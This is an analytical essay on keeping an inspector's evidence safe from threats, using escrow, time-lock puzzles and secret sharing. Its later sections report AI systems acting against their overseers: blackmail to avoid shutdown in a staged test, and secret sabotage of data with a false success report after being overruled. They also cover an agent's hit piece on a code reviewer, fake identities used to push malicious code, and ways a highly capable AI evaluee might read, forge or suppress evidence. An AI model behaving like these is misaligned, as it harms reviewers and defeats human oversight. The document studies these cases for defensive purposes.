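The manager can bribe or threaten the agent instead of the inspector, and the third party in Schelling's house bet has the same weakness. This may be easier if one agent holds evidence from many inspectors.

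Ayres and Unkovic considered an agent who would have to forward every match. They tentatively preferred one who could hold back allegations made in bad faith. But threats could make an agent with that power hold back true evidence too. The agency could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to explain each refusal in writing to a second body.

A court can also order an agent to keep a file secret, and an agent with an office and a bank account in the court's country will probably obey. The order may be justified, for example if the file is forged or names a protected witness, or it may come from a judge the plant has influenced. Both kinds of order are harder to enforce against an agent abroad. If the inspector has a dead-man's switch, the court can order her to keep postponing the release. She can't obey if the release date is fixed, though the court may punish her for setting up the release.

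The law can also force a release too early. American universities had to investigate harassment they reasonably should have known about, so Ayres and Unkovic thought the universities might fear having to act on unmatched allegations. They recommended keeping the escrow legally separate from the university or employer. This would also make it harder for an employer to press the escrow agent to search the deposits for unrelated matters, such as embezzlement.

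Finally, the agent can run out of money. In September 2024, Callisto announced that it needed $1 million to stay open (Callisto, 2024). It stopped creating new accounts and warned that, if it closed without a successor, it would have to delete survivors' records. Survivors would have had time to download their own copies, but not to find a match. Callisto's *From Darkness to Light* (2024) says that donors and the foundation Arnold Ventures saved the organization.

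### Encryption instead of an agent

Timed-release encryption could replace the escrow agent by keeping a file unreadable until a set date. Timothy May, who first raised the idea, relied on a trusted agent to release the secret on time, according to *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (2026). In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to stop anyone, including the sender, from opening a message early.

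Their best-known method hides the key behind a long calculation. The solver squares a starting number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*, and repeats this a set number of times. Because each step needs the result of the one before, sharing the work among many computers doesn't speed it up. Starting from 2, with *n* = 253, ten steps give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71.

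The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because she chose *n* by multiplying two prime numbers, here 11 and 23. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024. Knowing the primes, she can divide 1,024 by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 and use the remainder, 144, as the power instead. The shortcut saves little work when there are only ten squarings, but with trillions it lets her make in a moment a puzzle that takes others years to solve. A real puzzle uses an *n* so large that nobody else can find the primes. If she destroys them after making the puzzle, she can't solve it any faster than anyone else.

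Once the inspector has given copies of such a puzzle to the agency and a few newspapers, the manager can't order her to stop it. But somebody has to keep a computer running until it finds the answer, and the release date depends on a guess about how fast computers will become. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he said that two separate efforts had just solved it.

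The method also works only if there is no faster way to do the calculation. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, note that ordinary computers can't make a time-lock puzzle in a standard idealised model where the only tool is a function that scrambles its input perfectly. A puzzle for ordinary computers therefore needs a further assumption, such as that nobody can skip steps in the squaring. Ananth and Lin get around this limit with a puzzle that is itself a quantum state, so an inspector couldn't send it to a newspaper by email.

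A group of key holders can set the date more precisely. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) use an existing network, the League of Entropy, whose members jointly publish a new signature every three seconds. Each signature also decrypts anything encrypted for that moment. The inspector can encrypt her file for noon on 1 June without telling the network, and anyone with a copy can open it from then on.

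The members don't hold her file or know that it exists, so the manager can't ask them to withhold it. He would have to stop them from publishing the signature for noon on 1 June, which would also lock out everyone else waiting for it. *Are Voters Willing to Collectively Secure Elections?* (2025) describes a voting system in which the holders instead have a separate secret for each message. The public can detect a holder who cheats, but someone who wants to block one message knows which holders he needs help from.

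Both methods can replace an agent only when the file is to be released on a fixed date. As Gwern points out, it is hard to imagine how mathematics could be used to detect an assassination. The inspector also can't turn a timed file into a dead-man's switch by encrypting it again each week for a later date, because the copies she has already sent out will still open on their original dates. If she keeps all the copies herself so that she can postpone the date, the manager can destroy them.

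## Does sharing the power to release evidence among several parties help?

The inspector can divide the power to release her evidence among several holders so that she doesn't depend on a single escrow agent. In a threshold release, any *k* of *n* holders can publish the evidence together, but fewer cannot.

Ordinary locks are a poor way to share the power to release evidence. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the example of eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method does the same thing by giving each person one number.

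### Splitting a key

Suppose the inspector encrypts her file with the number 5 as the key and wants any two of three holders to be able to open it. She picks a second number at random, here 3, and uses the line *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The holders each get one of the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 0 and 3.

Any two points determine the line. The value changes from 8 to 0 between the first and second holders' points, a step of −8, which is equivalent to 3 when only remainders after division by 11 count. Going back one step from the first point gives the key, 8 − 3 = 5. The value changes by −5, equivalent to 6, over the two steps between the first and third holders' points. That is again 3 per step, so it gives the same key.

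One holder alone learns nothing about the key. The first holder knows that the line has the value 8 at 1, but a key of 0 would fit with a slope of 8, a key of 1 with a slope of 7, and so on through all eleven possible keys. Since the inspector chose the slope at random, each key is equally likely, and a faster computer would not help the holder. A real key is also far too long to find by trying every number.

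To require three holders, she uses a curve with two random numbers instead of one. A threshold of *k* takes *k* − 1 random numbers. The manager has to silence *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* holders to block the release, and *k* holders have to collude to publish too early. Shamir suggested setting *n* to 2*k* − 1, as in a 3-of-5 scheme, where the file can still be opened if two shares are destroyed and a thief with two shares can't read it.

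### How many holders have to give in

Suppose the manager threatens all five holders, and each gives in with probability 0.3 regardless of what the others do. He silences a 3-of-5 scheme if at least three give in, which has a probability of

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.16.

| Holders needed to publish | Chance of silence if each gives in 30% of the time | If each gives in 70% of the time |
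|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 30% | 70% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 3% | 53% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 of 5 | 83% | 99.8% |

A 3-of-5 scheme is safer than a single holder only if each holder is more likely to resist than to give in. If the holders are frightened, it is less safe, because the manager can expect at least three of them to give in. In both columns, letting any one holder publish is safer than relying on a single holder, and requiring all five is less safe.

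### When one attack frightens everyone

These figures depend on each holder's fear being independent of the others'. But if the manager burns one holder's car, the other four will hear about it and may become afraid too.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack that everyone notices, and each holder gives in with probability 0.9 after an attack and 0.15 otherwise. Each holder still gives in 30% of the time on average. But the chance that all five give in, which is what it takes to silence a 1-of-5 scheme, rises from 0.2% to 12%. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the chance of silence rises only from 16% to 22%. The 1-of-5 scheme is still safer, but it loses most of the advantage it would have if holders gave in independently.

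*The plunder of the San José de Uré river* (Delpuech, 2023) describes fear spreading in this way after the murder of Rafael Moreno, the Colombian journalist who had begun sharing his files with Forbidden Stories. Many journalists in the region stopped investigating, and some left the country. Moreno had given two USB keys to his cousin and collaborator, Yamir Pico. In May 2023, just after Pico's bodyguards had gone home, two gunmen broke into his flat. They took the keys, his computer and his notes, and told him he would die if he touched the story again. Pico fled with his family two days later.

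Walter Álvarez, a friend who had joined Moreno on reporting trips, had already dropped the investigation when someone killed his 22-year-old son that August. Álvarez believes the killers wanted to silence him, though nobody has established their motive. If he is right, dropping the investigation did not protect him. Other holders who heard about the killing might be more frightened, but they would also have less reason to think silence would keep them safe.

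### Bribing five people and threatening five people

Extra holders make bribery more expensive even if they are all equally corrupt. Suppose suppressing the evidence is worth 60 to the plant, and each holder wants 30 to keep quiet. If any one of them can publish, the manager has to pay them all, so he breaks even with two holders and loses money with three. The nearly free pivotal bribes that can corrupt a committee don't work here, because each holder's silence is decisive. They could work against a 3-of-5 scheme, where no single holder can publish if the other four stay quiet.

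Threats lose their value much more slowly than bribes as the number of holders grows, even if some holders refuse. Suppose each holder complies nine times in ten, and the manager spends 10 punishing each one who refuses. The table compares holders who decide independently with holders who all comply or all refuse together.

| Holders, any one of whom can publish | Manager's gain from bribes | From threats, if holders decide independently | From threats, if they decide together |
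|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | −30 | 41 | 51 |
| 5 | −90 | 30 | 49 |
| 14 | −360 | −0.3 | 40 |

Three holders are enough to make bribery unprofitable, but making threats unprofitable takes fourteen, and only works if they decide independently. If they decide together, threats are still profitable with fifty holders.

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, an agency randomly investigates some plants that nobody has reported. An extension to several inspectors shows that if the agency investigated only after reports, a manager who gains by dumping could silence every inspector, however many there are, with threats that are never carried out in equilibrium.

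Suppose five inspectors visit the plant, and each adverse report adds 20 percentage points to the chance of an investigation. As in the example with one inspector, an investigation of a dumping plant is worth 4 to an inspector who has reported it and 1 to an inspector who hasn't. The manager threatens each inspector with a harm of 17 if investigators come.

If none of the others reports the dumping, an inspector who does has a one in five chance of ending up with 4 − 17 = −13, so she gets −2.6 on average, compared with 0 if she keeps quiet. If the other four all report it, she gets −13 by joining them and an average of 0.8 × (1 − 17) = −12.8 by keeping quiet. She does better by keeping quiet in both cases, and also when only some of the others report. So nobody reports the dumping, no investigators come, and the manager harms nobody. With more inspectors he would need to make a bigger threat,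 but he still wouldn't have to carry it out.

A rule that triggers an investigation after three reports can make inspectors willing to report despite the threat. If each is sure that at least three others will report the dumping, her silence can't prevent the investigation or protect her, so she may as well tell the truth. But if each expects the others to keep quiet, her report would achieve nothing. Chassang and Padró i Miquel assume that the manager gets whichever of these outcomes he prefers. That assumption is pessimistic for colleagues who trust one another, but reasonable for strangers who have each had a threatening phone call.

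People who hold shares of a key are in much the same position if the evidence can come out only through them. The manager can threaten to hurt them all if it appears, and he doesn't have to carry out the threat if they keep it secret.

### Holders in other countries

The manager can't rely on one threat to frighten everyone if some holders live where he has no influence. In the earlier example, a frightening attack raised the chance of silencing a 1-of-5 scheme to 12%. If three holders live in one country and two in another, and each country has an independent 20% chance of such an attack, that chance falls to under 3%.

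Under other rules, where the holders live matters as much as how many there are. If three of the holders in a 3-of-5 scheme live in one country, a single court there can block the release, and an official who seizes their shares can read the file. The inspector should therefore have at most two holders in any one country.

The Guardian's experience in 2013 is an example of shared custody under pressure. It was publishing stories from files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Some of the files concerned GCHQ, the agency's British counterpart. According to The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*, British officials demanded the files and eventually threatened legal action. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, told them that copies existed abroad, but they still insisted that he surrender or destroy the London copy. On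 20 July, a senior editor and a computer expert destroyed the hard drives with angle grinders while GCHQ technicians watched.

Twelve days later, the Guardian published a story about American funding of GCHQ. Rusbridger had decided to edit and report from the United States and Brazil. The release continued even though one holder had given in, as one would expect when any holder can publish alone.

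The other copies didn't stop the government from making the threat, though. Officials said they feared that Russia or China might hack into the newspaper's network, so they may have wanted the London copy gone even if the stories continued. The copies abroad also made it easier for Rusbridger to give in, because destroying his own would not end the reporting. If every holder reasons this way, the evidence may never come out, because each expects somebody else to publish it.

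Holders in different countries may also belong to the same organisation. The Guardian's lawyers feared that a British court case could freeze its reporting everywhere and force it to hand over material that prosecutors could use against Snowden. The newspaper then gave The New York Times access to some of the GCHQ documents, citing "intense pressure from the U.K. government", Voice of America reported. A British injunction against the Guardian would have been much harder to enforce against an independent American newspaper.

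Distance also helped in Moreno's case. After the gunmen took the USB keys from Pico, Forbidden Stories and its partners still published the results of Moreno's last investigation in October 2023. They had evidence besides his files. Delpuech reports that Cuestión Pública, a Colombian newsroom, obtained an internal report by the regional environmental agency, which confirmed that somebody had been taking material from the river without permits. An organisation that can investigate for itself is harder to stop than one that can only release a file, because it can look for other evidence if the file is destroyed.

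But the consortium had published its first stories worldwide in April 2023, a month before the gunmen visited Pico. Joint publication kept the coverage going, but it did not make it safe for local people to work on the story.

### What threatened journalists report

Forbidden Stories' *Exclusive Global Survey* (2026) asked 204 threatened journalists in 53 countries what their attackers feared most. A global journalistic investigation was chosen by 68%, legal action by 17% and a statement by a non-governmental organisation by 15%. Public authorities had threatened 77% of respondents, while criminal or armed groups had threatened 36%. A party with the power to release evidence may be little use if it is in the same country as a threatener who controls the local police.

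Moreno had contacted an escrow called the SafeBox Network. Of the members who had made their membership public, 65% reported a change afterwards, such as fewer threats or a less aggressive attitude. Seventy members said the network had let them carry out investigations that would otherwise have been too dangerous. Leonardo Ponce, an editor in Ecuador, said several politicians had told him they now "think twice" before trying to silence journalists like him.

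This is the most direct evidence that shared custody deters threats, but it is not strong. Forbidden Stories runs the network and recruited 78% of the respondents from it. The question about changes listed a drop in threats as an example answer, and journalists who had been killed could not reply. The survey also did not compare members with similar journalists outside the network. Ponce's account is more informative than the percentages because it describes threateners who knew about the arrangement and said it affected them.

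### Holders the manager can't find

The manager can't telephone holders whose names he doesn't know. Moreno was already dead when Forbidden Stories assembled the 30 journalists who continued his work, so his killers could not have had a list of them. But they could have pressured Forbidden Stories itself. Its *DIRECTORY* leaves out members who want their membership kept private, so a threatener who doesn't find a journalist's name there can't be sure that nobody else has her files.

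For deterrence, the manager should know that the holders exist but not who they are. It also helps if the holders don't know one another, because a frightened holder then can't name the others. But this makes it harder for them to combine their shares. Each could send their share to a newspaper, which would open the file once it had enough shares, but the manager could then threaten the newspaper.

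A holder can also give in to a threat by supplying a false share instead of openly refusing. If the second holder in the first example claims that his share is 1 instead of 0, he and the first holder calculate a key of 4 instead of 5, and the file does not open. The first and third holders can still recover 5 without the second, which would reveal the problem. If only the first two holders were left, the failed key would show that a share was wrong but not which one.

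### Rotation and random pairs

Suppose the agency follows Schelling's suggestion and draws two of its 20 inspectors at random on the morning of each visit. To suppress a finding, the manager needs both of them. If the same pair always came, he could be certain of success by corrupting two people, but with random pairs he could corrupt ten and still have only a 24% chance that both visitors were corrupt. If he waits to see who comes, he has to approach each inspector without knowing whether her partner will report him.

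Paying ten inspectors 30 each in advance would cost him 300, for a one in four chance of saving 60. But he could tell all 20 that he would hurt any pair who reported the plant. If they believed him, he would spend nothing. Rotation protects them mainly when he can't reach them all beforehand, or can't plausibly claim that he would find whichever pair came.

The inspector can rotate the holders of her key in a similar way. Shamir points out that she can issue new shares without changing the key. If she replaces the line with 5 + 7*x*, the shares become 1, 8 and 4. A thief who stole the first holder's old share and later steals the second holder's new one has 8 and 8, which give a key of 8 instead of 5. However, two former holders who kept their old shares can still open the file, so each rotation leaves more people who might leak the file.

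### The risk of leaks

An early leak could warn the manager to remove the pipe before the agency arrives, or expose the workers who showed it to the inspector. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking a share, independently of the others. The table compares the resulting risk of an early leak with the chance of silence when an attack can frighten everyone.

| Holders needed to publish | Chance that threats silence them | Chance of an early leak |
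|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 30% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 19% | 2% |
| 3 of 5 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 65% | Almost 0% |

Letting any one of the five holders publish protects best against threats but carries the highest risk of a leak. Requiring two of them to act together cuts that risk by nine-tenths but raises the risk of silence by about half. This may be worthwhile if the file names people whom the plant could hurt, but may not be if it contains only a laboratory certificate.

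WikiLeaks lost control of its American diplomatic cables after spreading an encrypted copy too widely. In 2010 its founder, Julian Assange, gave the Guardian journalist David Leigh a password to a file of more than 250,000 cables. WikiLeaks later posted a large archive of its material that included an encrypted file of the cables, to keep the material available if attackers took down its website, according to NDTV (2011). Leigh and a colleague then printed the password in a book. WikiLeaks couldn't change the password on copies that other people had already made, a witness told a court hearing reported by Computer Weekly. After a German newspaper revealed that the password was public, people opened the file and the unredacted cables spread.

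Splitting the key among several newspapers might not have prevented this. Leigh needed to read the cables to write about them, so he would eventually have needed the whole key. A threshold protects evidence only until enough holders combine their shares. It works better for a file that nobody needs to read before its release than for one that journalists have to check first.

Requiring too many holders to cooperate is risky even if nobody threatens them. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election whose results could be decrypted only by combining key parts held by three trustees. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes its statement). For the repeat it required only two of the three parts. This lets the election survive one lost key or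 one frightened trustee, but it also lets two trustees collude to read individual votes, which previously would have taken all three.

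## Have AI systems threatened the people who check them?

AI models often produced blackmail threats in staged tests in 2025, but current models rarely or never do so in the same tests. Outside tests, the nearest thing to a threat against a verifier came from an AI agent, which is a model with software tools that let it act by itself, for example by sending emails or publishing web pages. In February 2026, the agent published an attack on a volunteer code reviewer, who did not give in.

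### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test involving a fictional company. According to OKdiario's *Esta IA intentó chantajear a un directivo*, Claude had access to the company's email and learned from it that an executive was having an affair and had scheduled Claude's shutdown for 5 p.m. Claude threatened to tell his wife and his superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown, and promised to keep the affair secret if he did. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time. Other companies' models sometimes did too.

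The test is good evidence that models can make a complete threat without anyone telling them to. The executive could expect harm if he refused and safety if he complied, the two things Myerson says a threatener has to make his target believe. But the threat was credible only while Claude was running. If the executive had shut it down at once, it might not have had time to email anyone.

The test is much weaker evidence of how often a model in real use would threaten someone. The researchers deliberately closed off other ways to avoid the shutdown, such as getting somebody to revoke it, though they did not tell Claude to blackmail anyone. Anthropic said models preferred ethical alternatives when they had them. The executive also wasn't strictly a verifier, since he had ordered the shutdown himself rather than reporting to someone who could. Because he was fictional, the test can't show whether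 a real person would have complied.

### Why newer models pass

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which it released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the scenario on four models from several companies, and none of them blackmailed the executive, though some ran out of space before they finished refusing.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account of Anthropic's work, traces the blackmail to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. When the model was given an email account and a dilemma, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AI often does. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved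 more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked just as well, even though the conversations looked much less like the tests.

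Training on close imitations of a test can hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models. Haiku 4.5 is the only other released model trained this way, so the perfect scores of later Claude models are more reassuring.

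A model may also pass because it recognises the test. In the system card describing Haiku 4.5's safety testing, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of a larger set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Narration-of-Thought* suggests that the published scenario is now so well known that every developer's training teaches models to refuse it.

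Familiarity with the published scenario can't fully explain the improvement, because Sonnet 4 finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the scenario, and the advice conversations still made it behave better. But a model can suspect it is being tested even if it has never read about the test. Current models are therefore probably much less likely to blackmail people in situations like the published one, though their behaviour in unfamiliar situations is harder to predict.

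### Deceiving the checker instead

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in 14 recent models. They found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In one staged case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research assistant on a fictional AI project. According to the project's messages, it had objected to an experiment and the project lead had overruled it. The model reasoned in writing that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It then zeroed out data that the experiment needed and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project lead asked directly what the run had used.

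Threatening the project lead would also have alerted her that something was wrong. A model that can fool its checker may therefore do better by deception than by threats. If models blackmail less often, they may have become more honest, or they may only have switched to methods that are harder to notice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, in one of 20, while ten other models never did so in 200 runs combined. These samples are too small to rank the models. By the statistical method Lynch and colleagues use, a model with no secret interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. They had also developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test.

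### News of a shutdown at OpenAI

An OpenAI model in real use learned, much as Claude did in the blackmail test, that it might be shut down. Inc. Russia reports that the model was helping a researcher when it read in workplace messages that its copy might be shut down for an upgrade. It considered scheduling a task outside its environment that could restart it, but instead wrote handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption.

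The model threatened nobody, but this is a single case that OpenAI chose to disclose. The model could also still reach the researcher, who gave it the access key it needed to move to the new system. The blackmail test had ruled out harmless options of this kind.

### The matplotlib reviewer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free software for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He checks code that strangers submit, which makes him a verifier for everyone who relies on the software. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project requires that a human who understands the code be involved, and the maintainers had reserved this task for new programmers to learn from.

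The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it looked up his personal information, presented invented details as facts and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It also commented under the rejected code with a link to the post and the line "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online and the rejection stood. The maintainers also decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running it, so they wouldn't have accepted the code anyway.

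The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. The operator had used OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, and had switched between models from several companies. According to Shambaugh's account, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and described giving the agent only short instructions such as "respond how you want". The file describing the agent's personality included the phrase "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to "stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone.

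We can't be sure that the agent acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had been posing as bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. According to his activity data, the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but the operator could still have told it to attack him.

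### A threat or a punishment?

The attack was both a punishment and a demand. The agent gave no warning before Shambaugh rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues say it was trying to coerce him into reversing the decision, and the comment under the rejected code supports this. But the agent had already done the harm and didn't offer to take the post down if he changed his mind, so he had no reason to think obeying would end the attack.

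*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of AI misbehaviour, counts a message as blackmail only if the model contacts someone and implies that it will release personal information unless they comply. Shambaugh wrote that blackmail by AI agents was "no longer a theoretical threat", but his own case doesn't meet this definition. It is still strong evidence that an agent can harm a real reviewer.

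The post could still make later threats more credible. Unlike a manager who burns an inspector's car, the agent risked nothing like prison. Writing the post took little computing time, and Shambaugh had no way to trace the operator. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, this means a very low ρ, the multiplier on the cost of punishing someone. Other maintainers who hear about the post may expect the same treatment if they reject an agent's code, even if no agent has threatened them. The apology and the lack of further attacks weaken that expectation somewhat.

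Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew the author was an AI agent, he had already had companies that sell personal data remove his details, and he could spend hours drafting a reply the same day. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. He believes a similar attack would work on the right person.

There is no known case of a reviewer approving code because an AI agent had threatened or attacked them. But an approval given under threat would look like any other, and the reviewer probably wouldn't say publicly that they had given in, so we would expect to hear mostly from those who refused.

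### Fake supporters for malicious code

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put pressure on a real reviewer. The institute had given them a cybersecurity challenge with live internet access and had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and pressed one of them to approve the code, using several fake identities it had created. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

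AISI's account mentions no threat or bribe. The agent faked support from other people, so the maintainer had to resist social pressure and deception rather than fear. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone.

The agents acted outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. The test was unusually permissive, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the agents would do so in ordinary use. AISI also can't be certain that the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

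AISI later studied similar behaviour in an offline simulation. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra influenced a human reviewer more than six times as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The Blaze does not give the rates at which the models influenced reviewers, so the increase could be from a very low rate. Still, it suggests that newer models do not necessarily put less pressure on reviewers, even if they no longer blackmail anyone in the 2025 test.

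### Bribes

There seems to be no published test of whether an AI model would offer its evaluator something in return for a favourable report, though some studies come close. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between AI agents trading with one another. Between 3.5% and 38.1% of the emails were misaligned, depending on the model. The misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 were mostly explicit proposals to collude. Such a proposal resembles a bribe because it promises the other side a gain, but a trading partner's job isn't to evaluate the agent.

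*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) simulates corruption among AI agents that play government institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. A separate AI judge scores transcripts of their actions. The agents cannot bribe this judge because it is outside the simulation.

The 2025 blackmail test can't show whether models prefer threats to bribes either. Its designers gave Claude a damaging secret about the executive, which made a threat the obvious way to influence him. So even with a blackmail rate of 96%, we don't know what Claude would have done if it had also had something to offer him.

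## Do the defences hold when the audited system is far more capable than the verifier?

A few of the defences hold however intelligent the audited party is, because they leave it nothing to work out. The others assume that it has limited computing power, doesn't know who the verifier is, or can't reach the people who hold her evidence. The chemical plant's manager has one telephone and can't break a code. Suppose instead that the audited party is an AI system far more capable than the evaluator who tests it, and that the evaluator reports to an agency that can order the system's withdrawal.

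### What intelligence can't change

If the evaluator splits a key so that any two of three holders can rebuild it, a system that obtains only one share learns nothing about the key, however capable the system is. Cryptographers call this kind of guarantee unconditional. A computational guarantee is weaker because anyone with enough time could break it, so the evaluator relies on nobody knowing a fast enough method.

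Shamir's method is secure however much computing power an attacker has, provided its random numbers are truly random. In the earlier example, the key was 5, the random slope was 3 and the first holder's share was 8. A system that could predict the slope from the way the evaluator's computer generates random numbers would need only that share to recover the key, since 8 − 3 = 5.

If she encrypts her file, gives every holder a copy and splits only the key, the system can ignore the shares and attack the encryption. She can avoid this by splitting the file itself, one character at a time. Each share is then as long as the file, but there is no encryption to break. She should also deliver the shares by hand, because sending them over the internet would normally rely on encryption again.

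Richter and Kusner's proposed method for choosing whom to audit has an equally strong guarantee. It covers every possible way of analysing the sequence of audits, whatever the audited party suspected beforehand. Suppose a system thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee has reported it. If it always guesses that she hasn't, it is right 90% of the time. With the privacy setting δ at 0.1, watching the audits can raise this to 91% at most. To keep the system's advantage within 5 percentage points for someone who may file five reports, the auditor has to lower δ to 0.02, which requires more noise.

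Publication is hard to undo because, once thousands of people have read a finding, the system can dispute it but can't make them forget it.

### Encryption in 2026

People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If a system can search for weaknesses better than those experts, their failure is less reassuring. In 2026, AI models found several weaknesses that people had missed.

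In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages that was a candidate for an American standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack took the model about 60 hours to develop and verify. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, although the estimate for one of them fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸.

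In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Since 1999, computer scientists had assumed that the work needed to solve a certain kind of logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and hundreds of papers relied on that assumption. Both models found their methods on 16 October, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*. Neither method solves such problems faster in practice, and OpenAI was reasonably confident that its result broke no encryption.

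On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical problems behind two American standards meant to withstand quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, found that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the key factor is how the attack's computing requirements grow.

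An attack can be important but useless in practice. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes *n* to the power of 20 log₂ *n*. When *n* is 256, the second attack is slower, taking 2¹²⁸⁰ steps to the first's 2²⁵⁶. When *n* is 4,096, the second is faster, taking 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps to the first's 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The lattice attack resembles the second one, but the standards keep *n* at 256. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards' smallest versions. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will make the standards any easier to break.

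On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027.

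An evaluator who already uses those standards has no known reason to fear that a system could open her files today. But the people testing a new model may be the first to learn what it can break, and a model that hid its abilities from them could have found a weakness before anyone else.

### Reading, forging and suppressing

If the system broke the encryption on the evaluator's file, it could read the file early and might then hide evidence or take revenge on employees named in it, but it couldn't destroy copies that other people hold. Similarly, a system that found a shortcut through a time-lock puzzle would learn the contents first, but the puzzle would still open for everyone else. Such shortcuts are hard to rule out, and Eldefrawy, Terner and Yung (2024) warn that the foundations of time-lock puzzles are still "not well understood".

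Forged signatures are more dangerous to the evaluator than broken secrecy. If her dead-man's switch relies on a signed weekly message and the system can forge her signature, it can keep sending the message after she dies and prevent the evidence from being released. A fixed release date avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a signal.

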